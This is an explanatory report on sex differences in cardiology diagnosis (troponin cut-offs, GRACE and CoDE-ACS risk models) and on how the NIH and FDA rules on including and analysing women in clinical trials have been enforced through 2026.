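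The 2018 version of the international definition of heart attack recommended separate limits for women and men, but Lee and colleagues noted a year later that most health systems still used a single limit. The fifth version, which four cardiology societies issued in August 2026, makes sex-specific limits part of the definition of heart injury. L. Kristin Newby, one of its chairs, said in the American College of Cardiology's *Global CV Societies Release Updated Universal Definition of MI* (2026) that the aim was to avoid "systematic bias and underdiagnosis in female patients". HCPLive's *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction Replaces Numerical MI Type System* (2026) describes the document as a consensus statement to use alongside clinical guidelines. Another of its chairs, Nicholas Mills, was also an investigator in High-STEACS.

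The strongest argument for a lower troponin limit in women is that it identifies women at risk. Scottish women with levels between 16 and 26 ng/L fared as badly as other newly identified women with higher levels. There is much less evidence that using the lower limit improves women's health.

### Two trials of the cut-off itself

Researchers in Denmark and Canada designed trials to find out. *Danspot* (Strandkjær, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in 22 of Denmark's 23 clinical centres. The researchers first measured troponin in healthy Danish blood donors and calculated separate limits for women and men on five tests. The centres then switched one after another, in random order, from the manufacturers' uniform limits to the new ones.

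DANSPOT's main analysis includes only patients whose highest reading falls between the old limit and the new one for their sex. The new limits change the classification of these patients, so the result will not be diluted as it was in High-STEACS. The researchers will count deaths, further heart attacks and unplanned procedures to reopen arteries within a year, separately for women and men. The results for men matter too, because a higher limit could cause doctors to miss some of their heart attacks.

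The Canadian trial, CODE-MI, lowers the cut-off for women in 30 hospitals and leaves the men's unchanged. If men's care improves as much as women's after a hospital makes the change, the cause is probably something other than the cut-off. The trial's main outcome combines deaths, heart attacks, new heart failure and urgent procedures over two years. The researchers will also count the heart drugs and diagnostic tests that patients receive within 90 days, which should show whether doctors act on the additional diagnoses.

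Neither trial appears to have published its results by early December 2026. DANSPOT's registry entry, reproduced in Tundra Space's *A Study of Population and Sex-specific Troponin Cutoffs*, lists the trial as complete since February 2025, with 5,175 participants. CODE-MI's entry, copied on another website (Syfrah, 2019), dates from October 2024 and gives a target of 24,000 participants and an expected end date of March 2025. The new definition therefore made separate limits standard before results were available from the trials best able to test them.

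### GRACE: a risk score that left out sex

When doctors suspect a heart attack, they often use a risk score to decide how urgently to investigate. The GRACE (Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events) score estimates the risk of death from age, heart rate, blood pressure, kidney function, signs of heart failure, cardiac arrest on arrival, changes on the electrocardiogram and raised troponin. The score does not include sex. Doctors commonly treat a score above 140 as high risk and a reason to perform an angiogram within about a day.

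Wenzl and colleagues (2022), in *Sex-specific evaluation and redevelopment of the GRACE score*, tested version 2.0 of the score on records of about 420,000 patients, nearly all British and the rest Swiss. The patients had acute coronary syndromes without ST elevation, the electrocardiogram pattern that calls for immediate treatment. The AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.86 in men and 0.82 in women. The score also underestimated women's risk, so it placed some high-risk women in groups for which early angiography is not indicated.

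The researchers then used machine learning to build a new version, GRACE 3.0, that takes sex into account. In patients whose data had not been used to build the model, its AUC was 0.91 in men and 0.87 in women. It was well calibrated and moved some women into the high-risk group.

The AUC was four points lower in women than in men both before and after the score was rebuilt, so the new version still ranked women's risks less well. For women, the improvement in calibration mattered more than the gain in AUC, because doctors act on whether the predicted risk passes a threshold. The old and new versions were also evaluated on different sets of patients, so the five-point gain in AUC for each sex may partly reflect differences between those patients.

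A better score would not necessarily close the treatment gap. In High-STEACS, women with heart injury had a slightly higher average GRACE score than men (147 against 140) but still had far fewer angiograms. If doctors had followed the score, women would not have had far fewer angiograms, even if the score underestimated their risk.

### CoDE-ACS: troponin without a single cut-off

With a cut-off of 16 ng/L, a troponin reading of 15 counts as normal and 17 as abnormal, although the two readings provide almost the same information. CoDE-ACS, a machine-learning system, instead combines the troponin level itself with other facts about the patient to estimate the probability of a heart attack on a scale from 0 to 100. Doudesis, Lee and colleagues trained it on 10,038 patients from High-STEACS, 48% of them women (*Machine learning for diagnosis of myocardial infarction using cardiac troponin concentrations*,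 2023).

The other inputs include age, sex, kidney function, chest pain, previous heart disease, blood pressure and the electrocardiogram. The model also uses the time since symptoms began, because troponin takes hours to rise and a low reading is less reassuring 90 minutes after the pain starts than six hours after. The system has separate models for patients with troponin above and below the 99th percentile for their sex. Each model combines many small decision trees. The separate limits for women and men are therefore still used, but they no longer determine the result on their own.

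Doudesis and colleagues tested the system on 10,286 patients, 35% of them women, from seven studies in six countries. Its AUC was 0.953. A score below 3 put 61% of patients in the low-probability group at the first blood test, and 99.6% of them had not had a heart attack. The usual rule, a troponin level below 5 ng/L, ruled out a heart attack in only 27% of patients, with about the same reliability. A score of 61 or more flagged 10% of patients, and 75.5% of them had had a heart attack. The sex-specific cut-offs flagged 16% of patients, and 63.6% of them had had one.

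A low CoDE-ACS score was about equally reliable for women and men, but a high score was correct for 67.5% of the women who received one, compared with 78.5% of the men. Results above the cut-offs were also less reliable for women. In the training data, 41.9% of women above their cut-off had a heart attack (1,339 of 3,199), compared with 57.4% of men (1,746 of 3,040). The gap is smaller for CoDE-ACS, at 11 points rather than 15.5, but the figures come from different patients, so they do not prove that the model narrowed it.

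Label shift, a difference in disease rates between groups, could explain much of this gap. In Bima and colleagues' study, 14% of women and 19% of men with suspected heart attacks had one. Because the uniform cut-off had almost the same sensitivity and specificity in both sexes, a first reading above it would be right for about 65% of women and 75% of men, nearly the same gap as for CoDE-ACS. The model also did worse on this measure in an American group where only 4% of patients had a heart attack, with a high score correct for 61.5% of those who received one.

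The diagnoses used to train CoDE-ACS are a more serious concern. Lee and colleagues warned that the physicians who reviewed the High-STEACS cases may have missed some type 1 heart attacks in women, because women had only half as many angiograms as men. CoDE-ACS was trained on diagnoses from the same trial to predict mainly type 1 heart attacks. If the reviewers attributed heart injury in some women with blocked arteries to another cause, the model learned to give similar women lower scores. Tests in other hospitals would reveal the error only if those hospitals had investigated women more thoroughly.

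According to MDedge, the researchers planned a trial that would randomly assign patients to have decisions about their care based on either CoDE-ACS or the usual troponin thresholds. They hoped to show that CoDE-ACS shortens emergency department stays, reduces unnecessary admissions and makes care more equal. Fewer admissions would benefit patients without heart attacks, but to learn whether CoDE-ACS helps women who do have one, the trial would also need to count the angiograms and prescriptions that follow a high score.

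## What the 1993 law changed in publicly funded research

The findings on pacemakers and troponin depended on enrolling enough women and analyzing their results separately from men's. Since 1993, US law has required both steps in large trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Women now make up more than half of the participants in NIH research, but reporting results by sex is much less common, partly because of how NIH defined and enforced that requirement.

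### What Congress required

Congress passed the NIH Revitalization Act in June 1993. Its rules on participation, which also cover racial and ethnic minorities, are in the U.S. Code under *Inclusion of women and minorities in clinical research*. NIH's director must ensure that every clinical research project the agency conducts or supports includes women. The main exceptions are projects where including women would be inappropriate for their health or for the purpose of the research, as in a prostate cancer trial.

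NIH already had a similar policy. In 1990, after criticism from the GAO, Congress's auditor, it told applicants that they needed a "compelling" reason to leave out either sex and that reviewers would treat inclusion as a matter of scientific merit. The Act made inclusion a legal duty and removed the common excuse of cost. Johnson and Fee describe how NIH officials had defended all-male studies by arguing that including women would require researchers to allow for hormonal cycles and recruit larger samples. Under the Act, cost can never justify leaving women out of a clinical trial. In other clinical research, it can do so only if comparable data on women are available from another source.

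The Act also requires NIH to ensure that trials with women are designed to allow a "valid analysis" of whether the treatment affects them differently. Congress left it to NIH to define "valid analysis."

### What counts as a valid analysis

NIH (1994) defined a valid analysis as an unbiased one, which on average gives the correct estimate of the difference between two groups. Researchers must assign women and men to the treatment by a fair process such as randomisation, judge the outcomes without bias and use sound statistics to compare the effects. The analysis "does not need to have a high statistical power", so a trial with very few women can meet the definition. NIH also limited the requirement to phase 3 trials.

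The number of women a trial needs depends on earlier evidence. If previous studies strongly suggest an important sex difference, the trial must include enough women and men to answer its main question separately for each sex. If they strongly suggest no important difference, researchers need not select participants by sex. When the evidence is unclear, the trial must include enough women for a valid analysis, though that analysis need not have high statistical power. NIH expected most trials to fall into this last group, because early studies are small, often have no control group and tend to measure indirect signs of benefit.

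Suppose a trial has equal numbers of women and men and the usual 80% chance of detecting its overall effect. That effect is then about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The standard error of the sex difference is twice as large, so a sex difference as big as the overall effect is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, and the trial has a 29% chance of detecting it. A difference that large would mean, for example, that men benefit three times as much as women. The analysis would probably miss it and still fully meet NIH's definition.

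NIH accepted this because a trial would have to be four times as large to detect that difference with 80% probability, and the agency could then afford far fewer trials. It wanted ordinary phase 3 trials to catch "major qualitative differences", such as a treatment helping one sex and harming the other. Hints of smaller differences could lead to further trials or to analyses combining existing ones.

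Pooling trials works only if researchers make their estimates available. Sixteen similar trials, pooled, have an 80% chance of detecting a sex difference half the size of the overall effect. If only a quarter of trials report results by sex, it takes about 64 trials to supply 16 estimates, and those 16 may be the ones with the most striking differences. Yet NIH has never required researchers to publish these results in a journal. Under its current policy, *Revision* (2025), researchers are only "strongly encouraged" to include the comparison in the articles they submit.

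### Who checks

NIH has the most control before it awards any money. Outside scientists review each application's plan for including women and, for a phase 3 trial, its plan for analysing results by sex. According to the compliance report of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, one of NIH's largest branches, an unacceptable inclusion plan must affect the application's score, and the institute withholds the award until the applicant has resolved the problem.

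After the award, researchers report each year how many women and men they have enrolled, and NIH staff can press them to recruit more. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Plans and Enrollment Often Fell Short for Underrepresented Groups* (2024) examined a sample of phase 3 trials (30, according to PharmaVoice). Most of the completed trials had missed their enrolment targets for underrepresented groups, and slightly more than half of the sample lacked required information explaining the planned study population. The office concluded that NIH monitored enrolment but had "limited success spurring improvement". These findings cover racial and ethnic groups as well as women, so they are better evidence about NIH's oversight than about women's enrolment.

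NIH tracked analysis even less closely. GAO's *Better Oversight Needed to Help Ensure Continued Progress Including Women* (2015) found that NIH's data system had no field for whether a trial planned to compare women and men, and that the staff who monitored grants had no standard place to record it either. NIH could count the women in its studies, but it could not tell Congress what percentage of its trials were designed to find sex differences. GAO had already asked NIH in 2000 to better implement the analysis requirement, and NIH had responded with more detailed guidance.

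### Women's share of participants

About 11 million people took part in NIH-funded research in the 2025 fiscal year. Of these, 57.8% were female and 35.3% male, with about 7% in neither category (NIH, 2026). GAO reported a similar share of women, 57%, in 2014, and more women than men in every year from 2005. Nuzzo (2024), in *Male and Female Participants in NIH-Funded Research Trials*, puts the average female share for 1995 to 2022 at 58% and argues that the common claim that women are underrepresented in medical research is therefore untrue.

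Nuzzo's total for NIH is correct, but most of those participants were not in trials that could show how well a treatment works in women. NIH's phase 3 trials had 720,577 participants in 2025, 6.5% of the total. The rest took part in smaller trials, surveys, long-term observational studies and other research. The total also includes studies that enrolled only women.

A single women-only trial can greatly raise women's overall share of participants. In 2022, women made up 81% of participants in NHLBI's phase 3 trials. Most of them were in one trial of 49,331 women from the Women's Health Initiative, a long-running study of older women. Without that trial, women's share was 48.2% in 2022, 41.3% in 2023 and 44.1% in 2024. A women-only trial can provide excellent evidence about women, but it cannot show sex differences because it includes no men.

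Women were a minority in the heart institute's phase 3 trials but made up 54% of participants across all its clinical research in 2024. That figure excludes single-sex studies and participants of unknown sex.

Whether 44% is too low depends on how many of the patients with each disease are women. GAO criticised NIH in 2015 for not routinely examining enrolment by disease, since heart trials could have too few women even if the total across all trials was high. NIH now publishes women's enrolment by disease category every year.

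Raising the share of women in a trial from 44% to 50% would do very little to help detect sex differences, because the variance of the estimated sex difference would fall only from 4.06 to 4 times that of the overall effect. Once women make up more than about a third of participants, the trial's total size matters much more than having equal numbers of women and men, and neither helps if researchers don't compare the results by sex.

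### Most articles still lacked results by sex

Stacie Geller and her colleagues have repeatedly checked what researchers publish. They searched leading medical journals for randomised trials with federal funding, and recorded how many women took part and whether the article gave any results by sex. Their first audit covered articles from 2004. *Inclusion, analysis, and reporting of sex and race/ethnicity in clinical trials* (2011) covered 2009, and Geller, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, covered 2015. These are the results for trials that enrolled both sexes:

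| Year of articles | Trials | Women's share of participants | Trials with results by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 46 | 37% (average) | 13%, including trials that only adjusted for sex |
| 2009 | 56 | 37% (median) | 25% |
| 2015 | 107 | 46% (median) | 26%, including trials that only adjusted for sex |

The table excludes single-sex trials, which accounted for 30 of 86 trials in 2009 and 35 of 142 in 2015. Although the median share of women was 46%, 16 of the 107 mixed-sex trials in 2015 had fewer than 30% women.

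Geller and colleagues found no statistically significant change in enrolment or analysis between the audits, but this is weaker evidence of stagnation than it sounds. Reporting by sex rose from 6 of 46 trials to 28 of 107 (p ≈ 0.07), so the rate may well have doubled. But even in 2015, more than two decades after the Act, about three-quarters of the articles reported no results by sex.

The 26% figure is also generous because it counts trials that included sex in the statistical model only as a covariate. Such a model allows women and men to have different average outcomes but assumes that the treatment has the same effect in both.

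However, some of the missing analyses did not break any rule. The audits included randomised trials that were not phase 3, which are exempt from NIH's requirement. Researchers may also have compared women and men and reported the results to NIH but not in the article. The National Academies note that NIH cannot make journals require analysis by sex. In 2001, a group of journal editors convened by NIH's women's health office called on journals to require it where appropriate, including when researchers found no difference. Geller and colleagues were still recommending stronger journal policies in 2018.

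### How much was due to the law?

Nobody can measure how much the Act raised women's enrolment, because NIH had no usable records from before the Act. NIH began its trend tables with the 1995 fiscal year, when the new rules took full effect. The 58% average for 1995 to 2022 therefore describes only the period after the law and does not show an increase.

*Women subjects in NIH-funded clinical research literature*, which examined articles from 1993, 1995, 1997 and 1998, comes closest to a before-and-after study. About a fifth of NIH-funded studies on conditions that affect both sexes included no women. Of the studies that included women, between a quarter and a third analysed results by sex. Neither figure improved significantly over the five years. But the Act exempted projects that had received their first funding before June 1993, and large studies take years to finish, so many of the 1998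 articles probably described exempt research.

Another approach is to compare NIH's trials with research outside the law. *Underrepresentation of women in randomized controlled trials* examined 300 trials from around the world, all published in 2017. The median share of women was 39% in trials with industry funding and 42% in the others, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.096). This is only a rough test, because the non-industry group includes every other funder in every country, not just NIH. The difference between age groups was much larger, with a median of 47% women in the trials with the youngest participants and 33% in those with the oldest, although women outnumber men in old age.

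Even good records from before 1993 would leave the cause uncertain, because NIH had tightened its own policy in 1990 and the FDA dropped its restriction on women in early trials a month after the Act. Both changes came out of the same political campaign. The Act may have kept enrolment high by making it hard for a later NIH director to abandon the policy, but the enrolment figures cannot confirm this.

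The evidence on analysis is easier to interpret. Congress required phase 3 trials to allow a comparison of women and men, but more than 20 years later most published trials still did not report one. Regardless of how many trials did so before 1993, the requirement, as NIH enforced it, was not enough to make this reporting standard.

### Posting results by sex

Congress addressed part of this problem in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. Researchers who receive a new or renewed NIH grant for a phase 3 trial must now submit their valid analysis to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The rule applies to grants awarded on or after December 13, 2017. It covers only trials that also fall under the general federal law on posting results, mainly trials of drugs, biological products and devices that the FDA regulates. A trial of an exercise programme would usually be exempt.

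NIH's *Inclusion of Women and Minorities as Participants in Research Involving Human Subjects* tells researchers to analyse each primary outcome by sex and to list these comparisons when they register the trial. Registration makes it harder to report only the outcomes with a striking sex difference. Posting the results also gives other researchers the estimates they need for pooling, even if the journal article omits them.

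Researchers who do not post the analysis risk losing future grants, because the Cures Act requires NIH's director to consider their compliance, "as appropriate", when making new awards. NIH has a poor record of enforcing the broader duty to post trial results. Heidt's *NIH Fails to Enforce Rules for Reporting Clinical Trial Results* describes an Inspector General's review of trials that NIH had funded in 2019 and 2020, which found that only about half had posted their results as the law requires. If a trial's results are not posted at all, the comparison between women and men is also unavailable.

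The audit of 2015 articles came too early to test the new rule. A useful follow-up would count how many phase 3 trials that began after 2017 have an estimate for each sex in their registry entries.

### Sex in animal research

NIH's policy on sex as a biological variable, in force since 2016, extends similar expectations to research on vertebrate animals. According to *The Integration of Sex and Gender Considerations Into Biomedical Research*, researchers must account for sex when they design, analyse and report a study, and must justify using only one sex, but they do not have to look for sex differences.

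Animal studies help determine what NIH requires of a later phase 3 trial. If the early experiments used only male mice, they cannot provide evidence of a sex difference, and the researchers will not have to recruit enough women to test for one.

*A 10-year follow-up study of sex inclusion in the biological sciences* (Woitowich, Beery and Woodruff, 2020) compared articles from 2009 and 2019 in nine fields. The share that used both sexes rose from 28% to 49%, but the proportion that analysed the data by sex did not change significantly in eight of the nine fields. Human trials have similarly included more women without doing much more analysis by sex.

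The policy does not usually force scientists to double the number of animals they use, although some objected that it would. A researcher who planned to use 40 males can use 20 males and 20 females and still estimate the overall effect about as precisely, if the analysis accounts for sex. Phillips and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in simulations, although it can fail when the treatment has opposite effects in males and females. Including both sexes also makes it possible to detect sex differences, though only large ones in an experiment of this size.

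Richardson and colleagues (2015) raised a more fundamental objection in *Focus on preclinical sex differences will not address women's and men's health disparities*. They argued that differences between male and female laboratory animals may not carry over to humans, whose health also depends on work, income, behaviour and medical care. They also warned that many small comparisons could produce false sex differences. Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney (2021) confirmed this second concern when they examined 147 of the articles that Woitowich and colleagues had collected. Most of the articles claimed a sex difference, but those claiming that a treatment affected males and females differently usually had not tested whether the two effects differed.

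Defenders of the policy reply that it never required researchers to claim sex differences, and that poor statistics are a reason to teach interaction tests rather than return to using only males. This answers the complaint about false findings well, but it does not address the point about human health, and results from mice cannot replace an analysis of the women in a trial.

### The rules and the money since 2025

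The inclusion requirements remained in force after the change of administration in 2025. In July 2025, NIH revised its policy to comply with an executive order from President Trump, mainly by replacing "sex/gender" with "sex" and updating the racial and ethnic categories. It kept the ban on using cost to justify exclusion, the definition of valid analysis, and the different rules for strong and unclear evidence. In May 2026, NIH repeated that phase 3 trials covered by the posting rule must report their analyses on ClinicalTrials.gov.

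These rules govern who takes part in research, not how much NIH spends on women's health. By the National Academies' count, women's health research fell from 9.7% of NIH funding in 2013 to 7.9% in 2023. Estimates depend heavily on what counts as women's health research, and GAO cites an NIH figure of 13.2% for 2014.

NIH then cancelled many grants, including 2,291 between February and mid-August 2025, according to an analysis reported by Higher Ed Dive. Those grants were worth nearly $5.1 billion, about half of it already spent. The analysis compared the women and men who had held the grants, so it does not measure how much women's health research was lost. In April 2025 the US health department also moved to end the contracts of the Women's Health Initiative's regional centres, but it reversed the decision within days after scientists protested. The Initiative had supplied most of the women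 in NHLBI's phase 3 trials in 2022.

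## What FDA's rules changed for drugs and devices

NIH's rules apply to researchers it funds. Companies fund most of the trials behind new drugs and devices, and the FDA sets the rules for those trials. Since 1993, Congress and the FDA have added five main measures on women in these trials, and the consequences for a company that ignores them vary widely.

| Measure | Who should do what | What happens otherwise |
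|---|---|---|
| 1998 regulation | Drug companies must count participants by sex every year and present results by sex when they apply for approval | FDA may refuse to review the application |
| 2000 regulation | Companies testing drugs for life-threatening diseases must not exclude people because they could have children | FDA may halt the trial |
| 2012 law (section 907) | FDA must report to Congress on who takes part in trials and publish an action plan | Nothing happens to companies |
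| 2014 device guidance, reissued in 2025 | Device companies should enrol, analyse and report by sex | Nothing, because the guidance is not binding |
| 2022 law | Companies must submit a diversity action plan for late-stage trials | The duty depends on guidance that FDA has not finalised |

### The 1998 rule on results by sex

In its 1993 guideline, FDA asked companies to analyse their results by sex but did not require it. *Investigational New Drug Applications and New Drug Applications* (1998) made part of that request legally binding from August 10 of that year. A company developing a drug must now tabulate its trial participants by sex in its annual reports to FDA. When it applies for approval, it must present safety and effectiveness data separately for women and men and identify any dose changes either sex needs.

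The rule covers only data the company already has. It sets no minimum number of women and does not require anyone to compare women's results with men's. A company could comply by reporting that 12% of women and 9% of men had headaches, without analyzing the difference. FDA seems to have expected more, since it wrote in 2000 that the rule would ensure analysis by sex.

In July 2001, GAO checked compliance in 36 new drug applications filed since the rule took effect. It counted an application as compliant if it gave results by sex for even one study, yet a third failed. Safety results by sex were missing from 17% of the applications and effectiveness results from 22%. FDA had approved all 36 drugs or judged them approvable, so it did not use its power to refuse the roughly one dozen deficient applications.

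The annual reports could show a shortage of women while there is still time to recruit more. GAO took a random sample of drugs in development and identified 75 reports that companies were required to submit to FDA. FDA never received 11 of them, 18 did not give the participants' sex, and 18 covered drugs with no trials under way. The remaining 28 contained the required table. A senior FDA official told GAO that the agency did not rely on these reports to monitor trials.

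FDA's own reviewers often ignored the analyses that companies did send:

| | Applications reporting a sex difference | Applications reporting a statistically significant one | FDA medical reviews that did not discuss the company's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 50% | 17% | 61% |
| Effectiveness | 42% | 14% | 58% |
| How the body handles the drug | 58% | 28% | 44% |

GAO found no case in which the company or FDA considered a sex difference clinically relevant, and no application recommended a different dose for women. For safety and effectiveness, these judgments may often have been right. If every company had run one test for a sex difference in safety, chance alone would have produced about two significant results among 36 drugs. Companies reported six, but many of them probably ran several tests.

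The decisions about dose are harder to defend. In a quarter of the applications, the company attributed an apparent sex difference to body weight and said that women did not need a different dose. Yet companies adjusted the dose for weight in only three applications, all for drugs given by infusion or injection. GAO could not tell from the reviews whether FDA's staff had considered the question.

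### Enough women, except at the start

GAO's report, *Women Sufficiently Represented in New Drug Testing*, also found that women made up 52% of all participants and men 39%, with no sex recorded for the rest. After adjusting for the types of drug in each survey, GAO found that women's share of phase 2 and phase 3 participants had risen from 44% in its 1992 report to 56%.

But the sample included only one cardiovascular drug, so it could not show whether the worst gap of the 1980s had closed. Women made up 34% to 43% of participants in the trials of each of the five diabetes and cholesterol drugs. By contrast, FDA approved one cancer drug for both sexes although no men had taken part in the main trials.

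GAO concluded that every drug's main trials had enough women to show that it worked in women, but its method was lenient. When a company had not reported a result for women, GAO usually assumed that they had the largest improvement listed in the company's summary, then checked whether there were enough women for an improvement of that size to be statistically significant. A drug could therefore pass this check even if it worked only half as well in women.

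Women were only 22% of participants in phase 1 trials. That was still about 95 women per drug on average, well above the 20 or so needed to detect a 30% difference in clearance. Most companies could therefore have measured a large difference in exposure if they had combined their early studies. But some drugs had almost no data on women. One company enrolled 104 people in its early trials, none of them women.

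### The power to halt a trial

In 1997 *FDA to mandate women in clinical trials* quoted Mary Pendergast, the agency's deputy commissioner, as saying that FDA had "tried to jawbone companies to include women" but that a quarter of trials still systematically excluded them. That figure came from the examination mentioned earlier of some 4,000 trials over the previous three years. But at an FDA workshop in 1995, a vice president of the Janssen Research Foundation had said that companies were enrolling more women, and enrolling them earlier, since the 1993 guideline, according to FDA's *Executive Summary--Gender Studies in Product Development*. Both statements can be true, because a company can recruit more women overall while some of its trials still exclude those who might become pregnant.

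AIDS had again prompted a stronger rule. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Proposed Amendment to Clinical Hold Regulations* (1997) reports that only 1,952 of 21,598 participants (9%) in federally sponsored AIDS trials in 1993 were adult women. In 1995, a national task force on AIDS drugs recommended that companies running trials for life-threatening diseases stop excluding women who could become pregnant.

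The final rule, FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Amendment to Clinical Hold Regulations* (2000), allows the agency to put such a trial on "clinical hold", which delays or suspends it. The rule also covers indirect exclusion, such as through an unnecessary weight requirement that few women meet. FDA said it would use the power only as a last resort, after talks with the company had failed. A company may run a trial in men alone if it is also running one open to women, or agrees to start one within a reasonable time.

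One objection was the long-standing fear that children harmed in the womb would sue. FDA replied that it had found no reported case in which a court held a drug's maker or sponsor liable after adequate warnings or informed consent. The few cases over experimental drugs involved pregnant women who said nobody had told them they were in a study.

The rule's main weakness is that it covers only trials for life-threatening diseases. FDA estimated that it received about 62 plans a year for such trials that excluded women able to become pregnant. Among all trials, a quarter of 4,000 excluded these women over three years, or about 330 a year. The two figures come from different counts, but comparing them suggests that the rule applied to only about a fifth of the trials that excluded these women. Some commenters asked FDA to cover all trials. It declined, arguing that a patient loses more by being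 excluded when her disease is likely to kill her.

The rule also does not cover studies in healthy volunteers. Phase 1 trials usually recruit healthy volunteers, so FDA usually cannot use its strongest power at the stage where women were scarcest.

By July 2001, a year after the rule took effect, FDA had not halted any trial under it. The rule may still have worked, since the threat of a halt might have persuaded companies to drop exclusions before FDA had to act. GAO did not examine whether FDA should have halted any trials, and FDA's records were too poor to show whether such exclusions had become less common.

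### Eight of ten withdrawn drugs

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2001), published six months before the report on trials, found that eight of ten withdrawn drugs posed greater risks to women. For four of the eight, the reason may simply have been that more women took the drug. The appetite suppressants Pondimin and Redux damaged heart valves, and most of their users were women. The diabetes drug Rezulin caused fatal liver failure, and women accounted for more than two-thirds of those deaths, but doctors had also prescribed it to women more often. FDA had approved the fourth drug, Lotronex, only for women.

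The other four caused more harm in women although both sexes used them widely. The blood-pressure drug Posicor slowed or stopped the heartbeat, especially in elderly women. The allergy drugs Seldane and Hismanal and the stomach drug Propulsid could cause torsades de pointes, a potentially fatal heart rhythm disturbance. All three lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart takes to recharge between beats. This interval is naturally longer in women, and male hormones seem to make the heart less sensitive to such drugs. The sex difference with these drugs is probably biological, and a lower dose for lighter patients would not fully remove it.

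These withdrawals are weak evidence about the rules on trials, because FDA had approved all but one of the ten drugs, Lotronex, before the 1998 regulation took effect. Better tables might not have helped much either, because trials are too small to reveal very rare harms. If a drug caused torsades in one woman in 10,000, a trial programme with 3,000 women would have only about a 26% chance of including at least one case. Measuring the QT interval in women and men is a better safeguard, because a modest average lengthening can be detected with far fewer people. *Food and Drug Administration Beyond the 2001 Government Accountability Office Report* (Jenkins, Munoz and colleagues, 2021) followed up by examining withdrawals between 2001 and 2018. According to the journal's publisher, Mary Ann Liebert (2021), QT prolongation was one of the two major reasons for withdrawal that this FDA team identified.

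GAO also warned against using withdrawals as a general measure of safety. Regulators consider the available alternatives when deciding whether to withdraw a drug. Rezulin stayed on sale despite known deaths until safer drugs with similar benefits were available. The antibiotic Raxar was withdrawn after relatively few reports because doctors had other options. Some harm came from misuse, such as taking Seldane with drugs its label warned against.

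### The 2012 law and Drug Trials Snapshots

Section 907 of the FDA Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 required FDA to report to Congress on how much women and other groups took part in the trials supporting new products, and on whether results for each group were available. FDA then had to publish an action plan.

The most visible result is Drug Trials Snapshots, a series of public web pages on newly approved drugs. Each page gives the number of women and men in the main trials and describes any differences between them in benefits or side effects. Companies face no penalty if a page shows that few women took part. FDA can publish the Snapshots only because the 1998 rule requires companies to submit data by sex.

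According to the annual summaries of FDA's Drug Trials Snapshots, women made up 40% of participants in the trials of drugs approved in 2015, 72% in 2019 and 56% in 2020. These swings mostly reflect which drugs were approved each year. A few large heart trials can lower the figure, and one osteoporosis trial with thousands of women can raise it. The Snapshots for individual drugs are more useful, because a doctor can see whether a drug's trials included patients like hers. They do not cover phase 1 studies.

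### Device guidance without force

The binding rules for devices are weaker. The rules cited in FDA's *Evaluation of Sex-Specific and Gender-Specific Data in Medical Device Clinical Studies* (2025) require a company to describe the patients in its study, including their sex. FDA asks for results by sex in guidance that it issued in August 2014 and reissued on March 31, 2025 as *Evaluation of Sex-Specific Data in Medical Device Clinical Studies*.

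FDA recommends more in this guidance than it requires in the 1998 drug rule. It recommends that companies enrol women and men in proportion to how common the disease is in each sex, where appropriate, plan in advance how they will test for a sex difference, and report the results in public summaries and labelling. It also recommends that they consider related factors such as body size. These recommendations are not binding, and a company may choose another approach that satisfies the law.

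The guidance describes a study of the HeartMate II, a pump that supports a failing heart, in which 18% of the 44 women and 6% of the 150 men had a stroke, or about eight women and nine men. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 24 percentage points, and body size might explain some of the difference. FDA's advisers recommended a study after approval to collect data on both sex and body size. This was sensible given the uncertainty, but women received the device before anyone knew how much higher their risk was.

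FDA also cites metal-on-metal hip implants as an example. In most studies that gave results by sex, women were more likely than men to need a repeat operation within three to five years. After total hip replacement, the rates of repeat operation ranged from 2.7% to 19.8% in women and from 0% to 14.6% in men. FDA advised surgeons to follow women more closely.

Even willing companies cannot follow the guidance for some diagnostic tests. They may evaluate a test on leftover blood samples stripped of personal details, and if nobody recorded the patients' sex, they cannot calculate how well the test works in women.

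### Diversity action plans and the 2025 drafts

The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022 went further than any earlier law on enrolment. It requires companies to submit a diversity action plan with a trial's protocol, and FDA to issue guidance on what the plan should contain (DLA Piper, 2025). The plan requirement covers late-stage drug trials and most device studies. Companies must set enrolment goals by sex, age, race and ethnicity, justify them and explain how they will meet them. The law does not set a minimum share of women.

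FDA published draft guidance in June 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *After Trump Executive Orders, FDA Removes Diversity Guidance From Website*, the law required the agency to issue a final version within nine months of the comment period's end on September 26, 2024, or by late June 2025.

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against diversity programmes and what his administration calls gender ideology, and FDA took its draft guidance on diversity action plans off its website. *Status check* (DiAngelo, 2025) reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then the nominee for health secretary, told senators he would finalise the guidance. After a court order, FDA began restoring deleted documents, including this draft, on February 12, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA begins restoring some documents following court order*. In July the court ruled that the guidance must return to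 the website. *Clinical Trial Diversity Action Plan Guidance Must Return To US FDA Website* (Sutter, 2025) reports that the court criticised agencies for not complying with the gender ideology order in a thoughtful way.

The draft guidance is not binding. Congress has made the plans compulsory, but only for trials that start enrolling more than 180 days after FDA publishes the final guidance, and the agency does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Companies therefore still have no enforceable duty to submit a plan. An administration that dislikes the requirement can suspend it by leaving the guidance unfinished, without asking Congress to repeal the law.

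Two more drafts, both from January 2025, concerned sex differences. One would have replaced the 2014 device guidance and added advice on gender, including the experience of transgender and nonbinary patients. It had disappeared from FDA's website by January 24, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). In March, the agency reissued the 2014 guidance instead. Because that guidance already recommends representative enrolment and analysis by sex, losing the draft had little practical effect on comparisons between women and men. The effect was greater for questions such as pain and use of health care, where social roles may matter as much as biology.

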